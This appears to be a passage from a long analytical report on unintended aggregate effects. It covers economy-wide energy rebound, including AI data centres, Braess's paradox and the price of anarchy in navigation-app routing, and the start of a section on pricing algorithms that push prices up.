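The Austrian figures come from a computable general equilibrium model, the most common tool for estimating economy-wide rebound. The model is a large set of equations describing how households and industries buy from one another. Researchers run it with and without an efficiency gain and compare the results, which gives them a counterfactual, but only a simulated one. Allan and colleagues (2007) raised energy efficiency by 5% in every sector of such a model of the British economy and found a rebound of 30% in the short run and 50% after about 25 years.

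*Why 'rebound effects' may cut energy savings in half* (University of Sussex, 2021) reports a mean rebound of 58% and a median of 55% across 21 studies with such models. The full review, *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021), also covers studies that use other methods. It concludes that economy-wide rebound may offset more than half of expected savings, although the studies differ widely in their methods, their assumptions and the mechanisms they include.

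Estimates from historical data vary much more. For the United States, Santetti's survey includes estimates of 13% and 104%. Both come from production functions (equations that relate an economy's output to its capital, labour and energy), but the two studies use different equations and cover different periods. Another study in the survey covers 55 countries and found a rebound of 90% in the short run and −36% in the long run. The negative figure would mean that countries eventually saved more energy than engineers expected.

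Santetti estimated that the US rebound is close to 100%, with savings lasting no more than three years. He treated unexpected changes in national energy use that economic activity and energy prices do not explain as changes in efficiency, then tracked energy use over the next few years. But if an unusually mild winter caused a fall in energy use, use would return to normal the next year, which could look like a complete rebound. Berner and colleagues (2022) controlled for many other economic conditions and still found rebounds of 78–101% in five countries, which makes the result more credible but does not rule out this kind of error.

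Models have a different weakness. Modellers typically assume perfect competition and households that choose the best option available to them, and they set many of the elasticities themselves. In the doubling example, raising $e$ from 0.3 to 1.2 turned a large saving into an increase in total use.

The dispute over whether backfire is common dates from the 1980s, when the economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes argued that efficiency gains tend to raise a country's energy use. In 1992 Harry Saunders showed that standard growth theory implies this under a wide range of assumptions. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2016) nevertheless found little support for backfire in existing research. It added that economists still understood economy-wide rebound poorly, especially the part from innovation and productivity growth.

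The studies that Santetti describes show a similar split. None of the five equilibrium models with reported results produced backfire. Three of the five earlier studies based on historical data had at least one estimate above 100%, including one for China and one of 300% for South Korea, but the third exceeded 100% by only one percentage point. Santetti's own monthly estimates also show net increases in US energy use in the 1990s. This selection of studies is too small to show reliably how often backfire occurs. An evaluator can reasonably expect a broad efficiency programme to lose about half of its savings, but should ask for specific evidence before concluding that total use will rise.

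### More efficient computing

Between 2010 and 2018, the amount of computation in the world's data centres grew by 550%, but their electricity use grew by only about 6%, to roughly 205 terawatt-hours (TWh). *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures as evidence that efficiency gains once kept pace with demand. Electricity per unit of computation must have fallen by about 84%.

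These totals for computation and electricity are not enough to calculate the rebound, which depends on how fast computation would have grown without the efficiency gains. If computation would have grown just as fast, the rebound was zero, and the gains kept electricity use from passing 1,200 TWh. If computation would not have grown at all, the gains caused all of the growth, and the rebound was about 107%, a slight backfire. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

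The recent growth of AI raises the same problem. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) cites a projection that data-centre electricity use will rise from about 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030. It also reports that AI servers in the United States used 53–76 TWh in 2024 and could use 165–326 TWh by 2028. The paper calls this pattern "consistent with a rebound effect", but the same pattern would also occur if AI became useful for more tasks and customers were willing to pay the old prices for it.

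Price elasticity estimates are more informative because they address how much of the growth comes from lower prices. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency systems that reward useful computation, collects several for rented cloud computers. The table applies the doubling formula to these estimates, assuming that doubling efficiency halves the price of computing. That would require savings on hardware as well as electricity.

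| Cloud computing demand | Elasticity | Change in energy use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Amazon cloud service, 2013 | 1.2 | +15% | 130% |
| Groups of virtual machines, highest average | 0.94 | −4% | 92% |
| Groups of virtual machines, lowest average | 0.63 | −23% | 55% |
| Spot and on-demand rentals | about 0.5 | −29% | 41% |

Only the oldest estimate implies backfire, although one category of large customers in the virtual-machine study had an elasticity slightly above 1. None of the estimates measures demand for AI specifically.

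Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied AI directly, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many language models. Customers pay by the token, a short piece of text. Better models cost more and also attract more customers, so they compared companies that sold the same open-source model on the same day. A 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens.

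Much of the extra business behind this apparent backfire may have come from rivals. If one seller cuts its price and gains 1,000 customers from another, the market has not grown. The elasticity for the whole market must therefore be smaller than for a single seller, and Demirer and colleagues read their result as evidence against backfire in the short run. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.22, so the seller-level elasticity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. In addition, OpenRouter's software sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so not all of the response reflects customers' choices.

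Demirer and colleagues do not settle how much AI use will grow in the long run, since businesses may take years to find uses for cheaper AI. Wiesner and colleagues argue that the long-run increase will be very large. Use of earlier digital services eventually reached a limit, since people can watch only so much video. But a reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers, can often improve its answer by computing for longer. Users may therefore put every efficiency gain toward more computation.

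The OpenRouter data partly support this argument. The price of GPT-4-level models fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they moved to better models. Counting tokens alone would miss this form of rebound if the better models use more energy per token. For translation and trivia, however, customers mostly chose much weaker models, which suggests that demand for quality levels off for some tasks. Wiesner and colleagues give a good reason to expect growing demand for computation, but they don't estimate the elasticity.

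Companies' efficiency figures also do not show whether total energy use has fallen. A common figure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy that a data centre uses divided by the energy that its computing equipment uses. Suppose the equipment uses 100 units of energy and the PUE is 1.5, for a total of 150. If the operator doubles the equipment's energy use and improves the PUE to 1.1, the total rises to 220. *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (2026), a paper on European Union rules for data centres, similarly argues that PUE cannot capture changes in demand. A data centre with a PUE of 1.1 could save at most another 9% of its energy by eliminating its overheads.

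Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Plateau That Never Comes*, propose five checks on claims that efficiency makes data centres sustainable:

- Metric: does the claim rest on total resource use, or only on use per task?
- Boundary: does it include manufacturing, water, waste and effects on local communities?
- Reinvestment: do the savings pay for further expansion?
- Burden shifting: has the harm moved to another place or stage, for example from training models to running them?
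- Governance: does anything binding limit total use?

They applied these checks to reports from Google, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, Meta and Equinix, and found that the companies described efficiency gains and purchases of clean energy but did not promise to limit total demand. The checks are good for catching claims that go beyond their evidence, but they do not estimate rebound, because a company can expand and become more efficient without one causing the other.

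### Energy saved or added where people use AI

Some people accept the growing electricity use of data centres because they expect AI to save more energy elsewhere. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026), in *The environmental impact of ICT*, give the examples of smarter heating and of video calls that replace flights. Increased use can also offset these savings.

He and colleagues modelled this for the United States. If AI cuts the energy needed for each unit of activity by a share $s$, and activity then grows by a share $a$, energy use changes by

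$$(1 - s)(1 + a) - 1.$$

The net saving is zero when $a = s/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the fractional cut in energy per unit of activity and $a$ is the fractional growth in activity. If AI cuts a delivery company's energy use per delivery by 20%, a 25% increase in deliveries cancels the saving, which is a rebound of 100%.

Researchers estimated how energy use would change if AI spread fully through the workplaces and tasks that current systems could affect. Use would fall by 0.22 quads (one quad is about 293 TWh) in commercial buildings, but rise by 1.25 in industry and 1.12 in commercial transport. The total would rise by about 2.2 quads, with 90% of simulation runs between 0.5 and 4.1. US data centres used about 0.6 quads in 2023. If the estimate is right, AI's direct energy use would be much smaller than the extra energy its users consume.

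The directions of these changes depend heavily on assumptions about how each sector responds to lower costs. The model represents this response as a number, and a sector's energy use rises when that number exceeds about 0.8. He and colleagues varied it from 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings and from 1.5 to 2.5 for industry and transport, which largely determined in advance which sectors would save energy. They chose these ranges because offices need only so much heating and lighting, while cheaper freight can attract more shipments. But they state that no estimates of AI-specific rebound exist for these sectors, and they borrowed figures from research on other technologies, including ride-hailing and self-driving cars.

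A stricter conversion of those borrowed figures halves the total increase to about 1.1 quads, though each sector's energy use still changes in the same direction. Most of the increase is also hypothetical so far, because AI is used mainly in office work, and He and colleagues found that less than 1% of tasks in industry and transport currently involve it. Their estimate helps identify where to measure, but it would be premature to record it as harm that AI has already done.

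### When extra use is worth having

People often benefit from the extra use that rebound brings, but calling rebound a failure assumes that this use has little value. Suppose a household burns 10,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of gas a year at 10p per kWh, and new insulation halves the gas needed to keep a given temperature. With an elasticity of 0.3, the household burns about 6,160 kWh instead of the expected 5,000. Its rooms are warmer, and its annual bill is still about £384 lower.

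The extra warmth from one more kWh now costs the household 10p. Before the insulation it would have cost 20p, and they chose not to buy it. The warmth is therefore worth between 10p and 20p to them, so they gain up to 10p after paying for the gas. If burning the gas does 4p of damage to other people, much of the rebound may be worth having, but if it does 12p of damage, none of it is, because the damage exceeds the most the household could gain.

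By this reasoning, even backfire can be beneficial. Watt's engines increased coal use, but they also drained mines and supplied towns with water. Jevons expected efficiency to bring more wealth and a larger population, but he objected because he was judging a different outcome, how long the coal would last.

So rebound is a failure in itself only if the evaluator chose total resource use as the outcome. There are good reasons to choose it when the resource is scarce or its use causes serious harm that prices don't reflect. The users who benefit may also be different people from those who lose out. Rottenberg and colleagues point to Ireland, where data centres use about 20% of the country's electricity and compete with households and public services for it. An agency that justifies an efficiency programme by promising lower energy use should also have to show that energy use is lower than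 it would otherwise have been, even if people benefit from the extra heating.

Gillingham and colleagues add that the size of the rebound depends on where the efficiency gain came from. A gain that costs nothing leaves people with more money to spend, which adds to indirect rebound. A rule that requires more efficient but more expensive cars leaves buyers with less to spend, so the rebound may be smaller. An estimate for one kind of gain may therefore be a poor guide to the other.

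### Caps, taxes and absolute targets

The mildest remedy is to plan for rebound. Brockway and Sorrell (2021) list higher efficiency targets and carbon taxes among the possible responses. With a rebound of 55%, a government that wants to cut energy use by 20% needs efficiency gains that would save about 44% if people did not change their behaviour. The extra gains are expensive because the cheapest improvements usually come first. If the rebound is 100% or more, efficiency gains alone cannot achieve the cut.

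A cap limits total use. Wiesner and colleagues, for example, suggest limiting the energy data centres can use to train and run AI. If regulators enforce the cap, backfire is impossible within it, whatever the elasticity. Anything one user saves becomes available to another, so efficiency gains make the permitted energy more useful without raising the total. But if demand grows faster than the regulator expected, prices can rise steeply and valuable uses may become unaffordable. A cap in one country may also lead companies to build their data centres in another.

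A tax discourages use by raising the price. In the simple model, doubling efficiency halves the price of the service, so a tax that doubles the price of energy would cancel the direct rebound. By the same logic, a 10% efficiency gain would need a tax of about 10%. In Kulmer and Seebauer's model of Austria, it took a 43% tax on fossil fuels to cancel the economy-wide rebound from a 10% gain, probably because most of that rebound was indirect.

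A tax high enough to cancel all rebound also prevents extra use that is worth having. A *Pigouvian tax* instead charges users for the harm they do to others. In the insulation example, a household taxed at 4p per kWh could still buy extra warmth that it values at more than 14p. But the government has to estimate the harm, and poorer households usually spend a larger share of their income on energy. Returning the revenue to them would help, though they would spend some of it on goods that take energy to produce.

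One objection to taxing AI is that it would suppress useful demand. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) replies that governments could wait until AI produces transformative economic growth, and then tax only firms with profits above a threshold. It also argues that unemployment and inequality matter more than lower prices. Waiting may be reasonable for a tax meant to address those economic risks, but it would work less well for a tax on electricity use, because companies would already have built the data centres.

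Gujral and colleagues would require anyone proposing a new data centre to show that it reduces total resource use across the whole system. This prevents a company from presenting a better efficiency ratio as a lower total, but the test is demanding. Suppose a new data centre uses 100 units of electricity and replaces other organisations' old server rooms that used 150. Total use falls even though the company's own use rises, but the company might not have the data to prove it. It would also fail a target that covered only its own electricity.

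The test would also block a data centre that increases electricity use but does a great deal of good. To allow for such cases, *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) would require an assessment before large-scale deployment that weighs social benefits against environmental harm. Wiesner and colleagues suggest prioritising uses such as cancer research over holiday planning. Both proposals require officials to judge which uses of AI are worth the energy, whereas a tax would leave most of those judgements to the people who pay for the energy.

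## Fast routes for each driver and congestion for the city

Routing can slow a city down even if faster routes don't lead people to make more trips, because each driver's choice of road changes other people's travel times.

In 1952 John Wardrop, a British traffic researcher, described two patterns that traffic on a road network might follow. In the first, which engineers call the *user equilibrium*, all the routes that drivers use between two places take equally long, and no unused route is quicker. In the second, the *system optimum*, drivers spread out so that their average travel time is as low as possible.

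A navigation app that finds each user the fastest route pushes traffic towards the user equilibrium. In *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, Cabannes (2022) measured how far traffic was from this equilibrium by the average time drivers could save by switching routes. In a simulation of Los Angeles, this figure fell to zero as more drivers used apps. Traffic may not have got faster, though, because the user equilibrium can be much slower than the system optimum.

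### Two small networks

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest example in 1920. Drivers can choose between a long road that always takes an hour and a short road that takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the share of drivers on it. If anyone is on the long road, the short one takes less than an hour, so they switch. At equilibrium everyone is on the short road and the trip takes 1 hour. For any other split, the average is

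$$(1 - x) \times 1 + x \times x = 1 - x + x^2,$$

which is lowest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost when each participant chooses for itself, divided by the lowest achievable total cost. Here it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

Nobody is worse off at the optimum than at equilibrium. Half the drivers still take an hour, and the other half take 30 minutes. But anyone on the long road could save half an hour by switching, and if they all switch, everyone takes an hour again.

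The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make everyone's trip longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes $T/100$ minutes when $T$ drivers use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road takes 20 minutes and every trip takes 65.

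Now the city opens a free link from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to use both narrow roads needs only 40 minutes, and others follow. When all 4,000 have done so, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. No driver can save time by going back to a wide road, because that trip would take 85 minutes.

The link lengthens trips only when there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers. Above 9,000, nobody uses it. With 1,000 drivers, it cuts the trip from 50 minutes to 20, so an evaluator who tested it only in light traffic would approve it.

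Even with 4,000 drivers, the link would help slightly if only 500 of them took it. Their trips would take 45 minutes and everyone else's 67.5, for an average of 64.7. The price of anarchy in this network is therefore 80 divided by 64.7, or about 1.24.

### The 4/3 bound

If every road's travel time is a constant plus an amount proportional to its traffic, selfish routing adds at most a third to the lowest possible total travel time, which means the price of anarchy can't exceed 4/3. This limit holds for networks of any size, and Pigou's two-road example already reaches it. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) describes the result as open to both optimistic and pessimistic readings.

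Real roads slow down much more sharply as they fill. Traffic engineers often use a curve in which delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. If Pigou's short road takes $x^4$ hours, the equilibrium trip still takes an hour, but the best achievable average falls to about 0.465 hours, so the price of anarchy is about 2.15.

The bound also assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, that everyone knows the routes and minimises travel time, and that the number of car trips is fixed. Apps can change that number, for example by showing live bus times that lead commuters to take the bus instead of driving.

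*The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 estimate that socially optimal routing would reduce lost time in actual cities by 15–30%. The San Jose simulation described earlier had almost twice as much delay under individual routing as under the coordinated plan. That ratio is not a price of anarchy and doesn't conflict with the bound, because delay excludes the time that trips would take on empty roads.

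Finally, the bound applies to models in which a road can accept any number of cars. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) gives roads a maximum capacity. It models a one-lane and a two-lane route that together can carry 2,700 cars an hour. With 1,500 cars arriving each hour and app users following advice closely, the average trip was shortest when 27.5% of drivers used an app. The average trip lengthened very slightly up to about 30% adoption and then stayed the same, so full adoption did little harm.

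With 2,100 cars an hour, the one-lane route reached its capacity when only about 15% of drivers used the app. Additional app users still chose it because it remained the quicker road once a driver got onto it. A queue formed at the entrance and kept growing, although the two routes together had enough capacity for all the cars.

### When better information makes trips longer

Information can have the same effect as a new road. Suppose the link in Braess's network is an old back street that only an app's users know about, and that non-users split evenly between the two original routes:

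| App users (of 4,000) | User's trip (min) | Non-user's trip (min) | Average (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

Users always arrive sooner than non-users, so each driver is right to install the app. Yet the average trip gets longer once more than a quarter of drivers have it. Above 2,500 users, even the users are slower than everyone was before the app existed. Comparing users with non-users would not reveal this, because users are faster at every adoption rate.

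Whether an app helps also depends on what drivers would do without it. Cabannes tested two versions of a Braess network with 100 cars. In the first, non-users know only the route across the link, and going from no app users to full adoption shortens everyone's trip from 4.25 units of time to 3.75. In the second, non-users know every road except the link, and the same change lengthens everyone's trip from 3.5 units to 3.75. Both versions have the same roads and the same traffic at full adoption, and differ only in the routes drivers take without the app.

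*Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) identifies which road layouts allow extra information to harm the drivers who receive it. The harm can't occur in certain simple layouts built by joining roads end to end or side by side. In every other layout, some combination of travel times produces it. Braess's network is vulnerable because its link crosses between two parallel routes. Almost every city has such links, so a map alone can't rule the problem out, but the result doesn't show how often real travel times cause it.

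Telling more drivers about a road can also harm those who already knew about it. Alqithami (2026), in *Endogenous Information in Routing Games*, points out that traffic in Pigou's network is optimal if half the drivers don't know about the short road. If they learn of it and switch, their own trips still take an hour, but the other half's trips go from 30 minutes to an hour. Alqithami proves that total delay can rise in this way on any network with at least two routes, given suitable travel times.

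### From the freeway to side streets

Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen (2016), in *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications*, modelled Los Angeles traffic with two kinds of driver. App users take the fastest route, while non-users know little about small roads or current travel times. Non-users also favour large roads because they expect them to be safe and quick, according to slides on the work (Thai, Laurent and Bayen, *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications*). The researchers varied the share of app users and calculated the equilibrium for each share.

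Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018) quotes a finding that app-based routing could add 0.34 million miles of driving per hour on small roads, a threefold increase, while reducing driving on large roads by only 10%. Total distance fell because routes became more efficient, so someone who looked only at the city's total would record a success. For the total to fall, the 10% reduction must have exceeded 0.34 million miles per hour, which means large roads must have carried more than 3.4 million to begin with. Small roads start with so little traffic that a modest shift from the freeways can overwhelm them.

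Such a shift may not require many app users. Cabannes modelled 20,000 cars an hour travelling along a freeway or one of two side roads, with non-users always staying on the freeway. App users filled one side road, then the other, and when 18% of drivers used the app, all three routes took equally long.

Traffic counts from Interstate 210, a freeway near Los Angeles, fit this account. Cabannes studied a stretch where Google Maps often recommended leaving the freeway. Between 2013 and 2017, typical rush-hour flow tripled at one off-ramp and grew by half at another. One afternoon in March 2014, travel times on the freeway and four side routes became almost equal between 4 and 5 p.m., as Wardrop's first principle predicts. A year later, rush-hour trips on the side routes took about 20%, or five minutes, longer, while freeway trips still took about 15 minutes. Cabannes suggests that new drivers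 filled the space left on the freeway, or that too few cars had left it to make a difference.

This evidence doesn't show how much of the change apps caused. The area was growing, and road sensors count cars but don't record where they came from or whether their drivers used an app. Cabannes thinks growth alone is unlikely to explain a tripling, which seems reasonable. Tracking individual cars helps somewhat. A study that did this in Fremont, California, found that 10% of the afternoon rush-hour traffic that belonged on Interstate 680 in 2019 was using two local roads instead, though some of those drivers may have known the shortcut without an app.

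The evidence from Leonia, New Jersey, a town of about 9,200 people, has similar limits. According to its mayor, traffic on Fort Lee Road rose from 4,000 vehicles a day in 2014 to 14,000 in 2017. Engineers design roads of that type for fewer than 6,300 a day. The town restricted access for non-residents.

The conflict in Leonia is partly about how to define a road's capacity. Cabannes explains that apps account for how many cars a road can carry in an hour, but planners also consider how many it should carry in a day. A residential street in an American city might be designed for 700 cars a day, although far more could drive down it. A fast route through such a street can shorten travel times and still harm the people who live there.

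### Six routing services in three Italian cities

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) provide more detailed evidence about adoption in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*. They simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome, using trips inferred from the GPS records of private cars. They requested routes from six services: Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox, and three versions of TomTom (fastest, shortest and eco-routing).

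For each service, the researchers raised adoption from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and ran each level ten times, with a different random selection of cars following the service each time. To imitate drivers with imperfect knowledge, the simulator randomly changed its estimated travel times for the other cars and then gave them the route that looked fastest. The researchers also repeated all the runs with light traffic.

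They measured carbon dioxide emissions and *route diversity*, the number of road segments that at least one car used. Diversity rose by about 1% at most at low adoption, then fell as the services sent more drivers down the same roads. The table gives the results for heavy traffic.

| City | Fall in route diversity at full adoption | Main roads' share of emissions, from no adoption to full adoption | Change in average emissions per car |
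|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | 18% to 36% | Largest cut at 70–80% adoption |
| Milan | 4–7% | 10% to 26% | Cut of 19–22% at full adoption with Google Maps and TomTom; largest cut at 60–70% with Mapbox and Bing |
| Rome | 10–14% | 26% to 34% | Largest cut at 20–70% adoption, depending on the service; rise of up to 9% at full adoption |

In Rome, four of the six services eventually raised emissions above the level with no adoption: Bing by 9.1%, Mapbox by 4.6%, Google Maps by 2.2% and TomTom's fastest routes by 0.5%. In light traffic, the services mostly reduced emissions, by 2–5% in Florence and 7–11% in Milan at full adoption. Results in Rome were again mixed, ranging from a 3.7% cut to a 2.4% rise.

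The cities probably differ because of where the services sent the extra traffic. In Florence it went to a main road with spare capacity, which helped until the road filled up. In Milan it went to several lightly used main roads, and in Rome to roads that were already busy. A mix of services gave similar results because their recommendations overlapped heavily.

Cornacchia and colleagues also simulated a plain grid of streets. When every car had the same starting point and destination, route diversity fell but emissions kept falling. When two streams of traffic crossed in the middle, emissions stopped falling at high adoption. Concentrating traffic on fewer routes therefore seems to do harm mainly where streams of traffic interfere with each other.

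The researchers requested routes for future dates to avoid the effects of accidents and roadworks, so the services based the routes on typical traffic. A live service could detect a jam on a main road and send later drivers elsewhere. The simulations leave out this correction, so they may overstate the harm at high adoption.

However, live advice can also concentrate traffic on one route. In Cabannes's detailed simulation of the Interstate 210 area, when more than about 30% of drivers making the same trip used apps, many switched to the same quick alternative, which then turned out slower than the app had predicted. Cornacchia and colleagues expect repeated feedback between apps and traffic to make concentration worse in practice. It isn't clear which effect is stronger. The results are good evidence that wider app use can stop bringing benefits, but the exact thresholds are not reliable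 forecasts.

The Italian results also seem to contradict those from Los Angeles, since apps moved traffic onto main roads in Italy but off them in Thai and colleagues' model. Much of the difference probably comes from what was assumed about drivers without an app. In Los Angeles they were assumed to stay on large roads, so apps spread traffic out, while in Italy they were assumed to take scattered, imperfect routes, so apps concentrated it. The evidence from Interstate 210 makes the Los Angeles assumption more plausible near a congested freeway. Elsewhere, an evaluator needs data on the routes drivers would take without the app.

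### Eco-routing

The route that uses the least fuel for one driver can use more once thousands of others take it. TomTom's eco-routing service weighs fuel use against travel time, but its emissions followed the same pattern as the other services'. In Rome, its benefit peaked at 70% adoption and then shrank, although it was not one of the four services that raised emissions.

Other research on eco-routing is divided. Shi and colleagues calculated equilibrium traffic for six American cities and found that eco-routing lowered total emissions. They also review an earlier study in which emissions rose with adoption in some cities and fell in others. *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*, from the University of Minnesota's Center for Transportation Studies, describes preliminary work by Michael Levin in which drivers who each minimised their own emissions could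 emit more in total than drivers who each minimised their own travel time. An eco-routing service therefore needs to be tested at high adoption in each city, like any other routing service.

### Google's simulation of Salt Lake City

Google's own researchers found a more favourable result. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021), they simulated Salt Lake City on a day in December 2020, with between 82,500 and 137,000 trips an hour. They first had all cars follow routes drawn from drivers' location records. Then they gave some cars the fastest route based on current traffic in the simulation, matching the number of cars to the number of Google Maps requests. These cars cut their travel time by an average of 6.5% and their carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7%. Among cars whose route changed, the reductions were 12.5% and 3.4%.

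These savings are for users. All the other cars kept their original routes, and Arora and colleagues did not report whether those cars' trips became faster or slower. They may have become faster, since a user who leaves a busy road makes room for those who stay. But in the table for Braess's network, with 2,000 app users, each user's trip is about 8% shorter than before the app existed, while the average trip in the city is about 4% longer. Google's figures are therefore evidence that the app improved its target metric, but they don't show whether traffic across the city got better or worse.

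Differences in traffic and adoption also help reconcile the two studies. Google simulated a day during the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were quieter than usual, and rerouted only some of the cars. Cornacchia and colleagues likewise found that routing services usually reduced emissions in light traffic, or in heavy traffic at low adoption. They found most of the harm in heavy traffic at high adoption, which the Google study did not test. Google also used up-to-date traffic information, which the Italian simulations lacked.

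Google may have underestimated the savings, because drivers in the comparison may already have been using navigation apps and the simulated users could not change route after setting off. Arora and colleagues expected larger savings once normal traffic returned. The Milan results support this, since the largest savings there came in heavy traffic, but the Rome results suggest that savings may not grow where the main roads are already full.

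### Tolls equal to the delay imposed on others

One remedy is a Pigouvian tax, here a toll that charges drivers for the delay they cause others. In Pigou's network at the optimum, one more driver on the short road delays the others there by half an hour in total. With a toll worth half an hour, the short road's 30 minutes of driving plus the toll equal the long road's hour. Half the drivers then choose each road, and the average travel time falls to its minimum.

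Drivers are no better off at this point, because each one's travel time and any toll still add up to the equivalent of an hour. The whole gain is in the toll revenue, so they benefit only if the city returns it or spends it on something they value. As with a tax on energy, the toll would burden poorer people most.

In Braess's network, a charge on the free link alone is enough to bring the average travel time down to its minimum of 64.7 minutes. This happens when the charge is equivalent to 22.5 minutes of travel time and 500 drivers use the link. The city would need to know the traffic level to set the charge correctly, and the right amount would change during the day.

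Carissimo and colleagues report that reviews of real road pricing find that its benefits exceed its costs. But these benefits come mainly from people driving less and depend heavily on good public transport. The success of road pricing is therefore weak evidence that tolls lead drivers to choose better routes.

### Steering drivers by recommendation

An app could apply the same principle without charging money. It would choose the route that minimises the sum of the user's own travel time and the delay the user causes for others. Levin's project aims to do this for emissions. The method finds the system optimum if the app estimates the effects on other drivers correctly, but that requires predicting how traffic across a city will react in real time.

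Drivers must also be willing to follow the app's advice. At the optimum in Pigou's network, the app would have to send half of them on a trip that takes 30 minutes longer than the short road. Few would accept this every day. Suppose they would accept a trip 6 minutes longer. The app can then send 10% of drivers down the long road, while the rest take the short one in 54 minutes. The average trip falls from 60 minutes to 54.6, which is more than a third of the possible saving. If the app rotated the slower route among its users, each would take it one day in ten.

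A simpler approach is to add some randomness to the recommendations, so that drivers with similar trips don't all get the same route. *Navigation services and urban sustainability* (Nanni and Pappalardo, 2023) uses simulations to show that this may reduce urban emissions.

Other methods choose what drivers see. Carissimo and colleagues simulated drivers who learned by trial and error in Braess's network, and a recommender that chose the signals each driver received. The recommender could steer even large groups to the system optimum, but it had to predict how each driver would respond. The researchers suspect it could not steer drivers who eventually learn to make the best choice for themselves.

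The choice of signals can also affect safety. *Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety* (Liu, Brown and Paarporn, 2026) models cars that exchange information. In some cases, wider adoption made accidents more likely, but this never happened under the best policy for sending signals.

Competition between apps creates a further problem, because each app's operator has a reason to limit the delay its users cause one another, but not the delay they cause rivals' users. If four apps of equal size route all the drivers in Pigou's network this way, and everyone follows their advice, 80% of drivers take the short road and the average trip takes 0.84 hours. A single app serving everyone would send 50% down the short road and achieve the optimal average of 0.75 hours.

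Wang and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games*, calculated how competition between apps and limited compliance by drivers together affect trip times on a Braess network. When drivers rejected any advice that they expected to lengthen their own trip by more than about 4% of the optimal trip time, the average trip was about 14% longer than the optimum, with little difference between one app and several. When drivers accepted increases of up to 20%, one or two apps could come close to the optimum, but the average trip was 5.6% longer than the optimum with four apps and 11.1% longer with eight. The four- and eight-app averages stayed that far above the optimum even when drivers followed every recommendation.

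This example shows that an app's control over its own users may not be enough to coordinate traffic across a city. A toll avoids this particular problem because drivers pay it whichever app they use. Wang and Anastasopoulos caution that the example does not establish how the loss depends on the number of apps in other networks.

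## Pricing algorithms that raise each other's prices

Sellers who use pricing software affect one another through prices, as drivers do through road space, but here the harm can fall entirely on buyers. Prices can rise in two ways. In a *cascade*, fixed rules repeatedly set each seller's price as a multiple of another's until the price becomes absurd. Learning algorithms can instead settle at a *supracompetitive price*, one above what competing sellers would reach in equilibrium, even though no seller agreed to it. A cascade is easy to spot and usually hurts the sellers too, whereas a supracompetitive price can look ordinary.

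### A $23.7 million book about flies

In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies were listed at about $1.7 million and $2.2 million. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes watching the two prices rise and working out the rules behind them.

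Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, presumably to offer the cheapest new copy. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so its price had to cover that purchase. Each rule makes sense if the other seller's price doesn't change.

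If $b_t$ is bordeebook's price on day $t$, then its price a day later is

$$b_{t+1} = 1.270589 \times 0.9983 \times b_t \approx 1.268\, b_t.$$

The price therefore rose by about 27% a day, doubling about every three days. Ten daily increases multiplied bordeebook's price by 10.8, from $2.2 million to its peak of $23.7 million on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. At 27% a day, profnath's price would have taken about 41 days to climb from $106.23 to the $1.7 million that Eisen's laboratory first saw.

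More generally, suppose one seller multiplies its rival's price by $a$ and the rival multiplies the result by $b$. Each round multiplies both prices by $ab$, so they grow without limit if $ab$ is above 1 and fall towards zero if it is below 1. If more sellers form a ring, each basing its price on the previous seller's, the factor is the product of all their multipliers. A single multiplier of 1.270589 would outweigh as many as 140 sellers who each undercut by profnath's 0.17%, so an inspector who found that nearly every seller undercut its rival could still miss the cascade.

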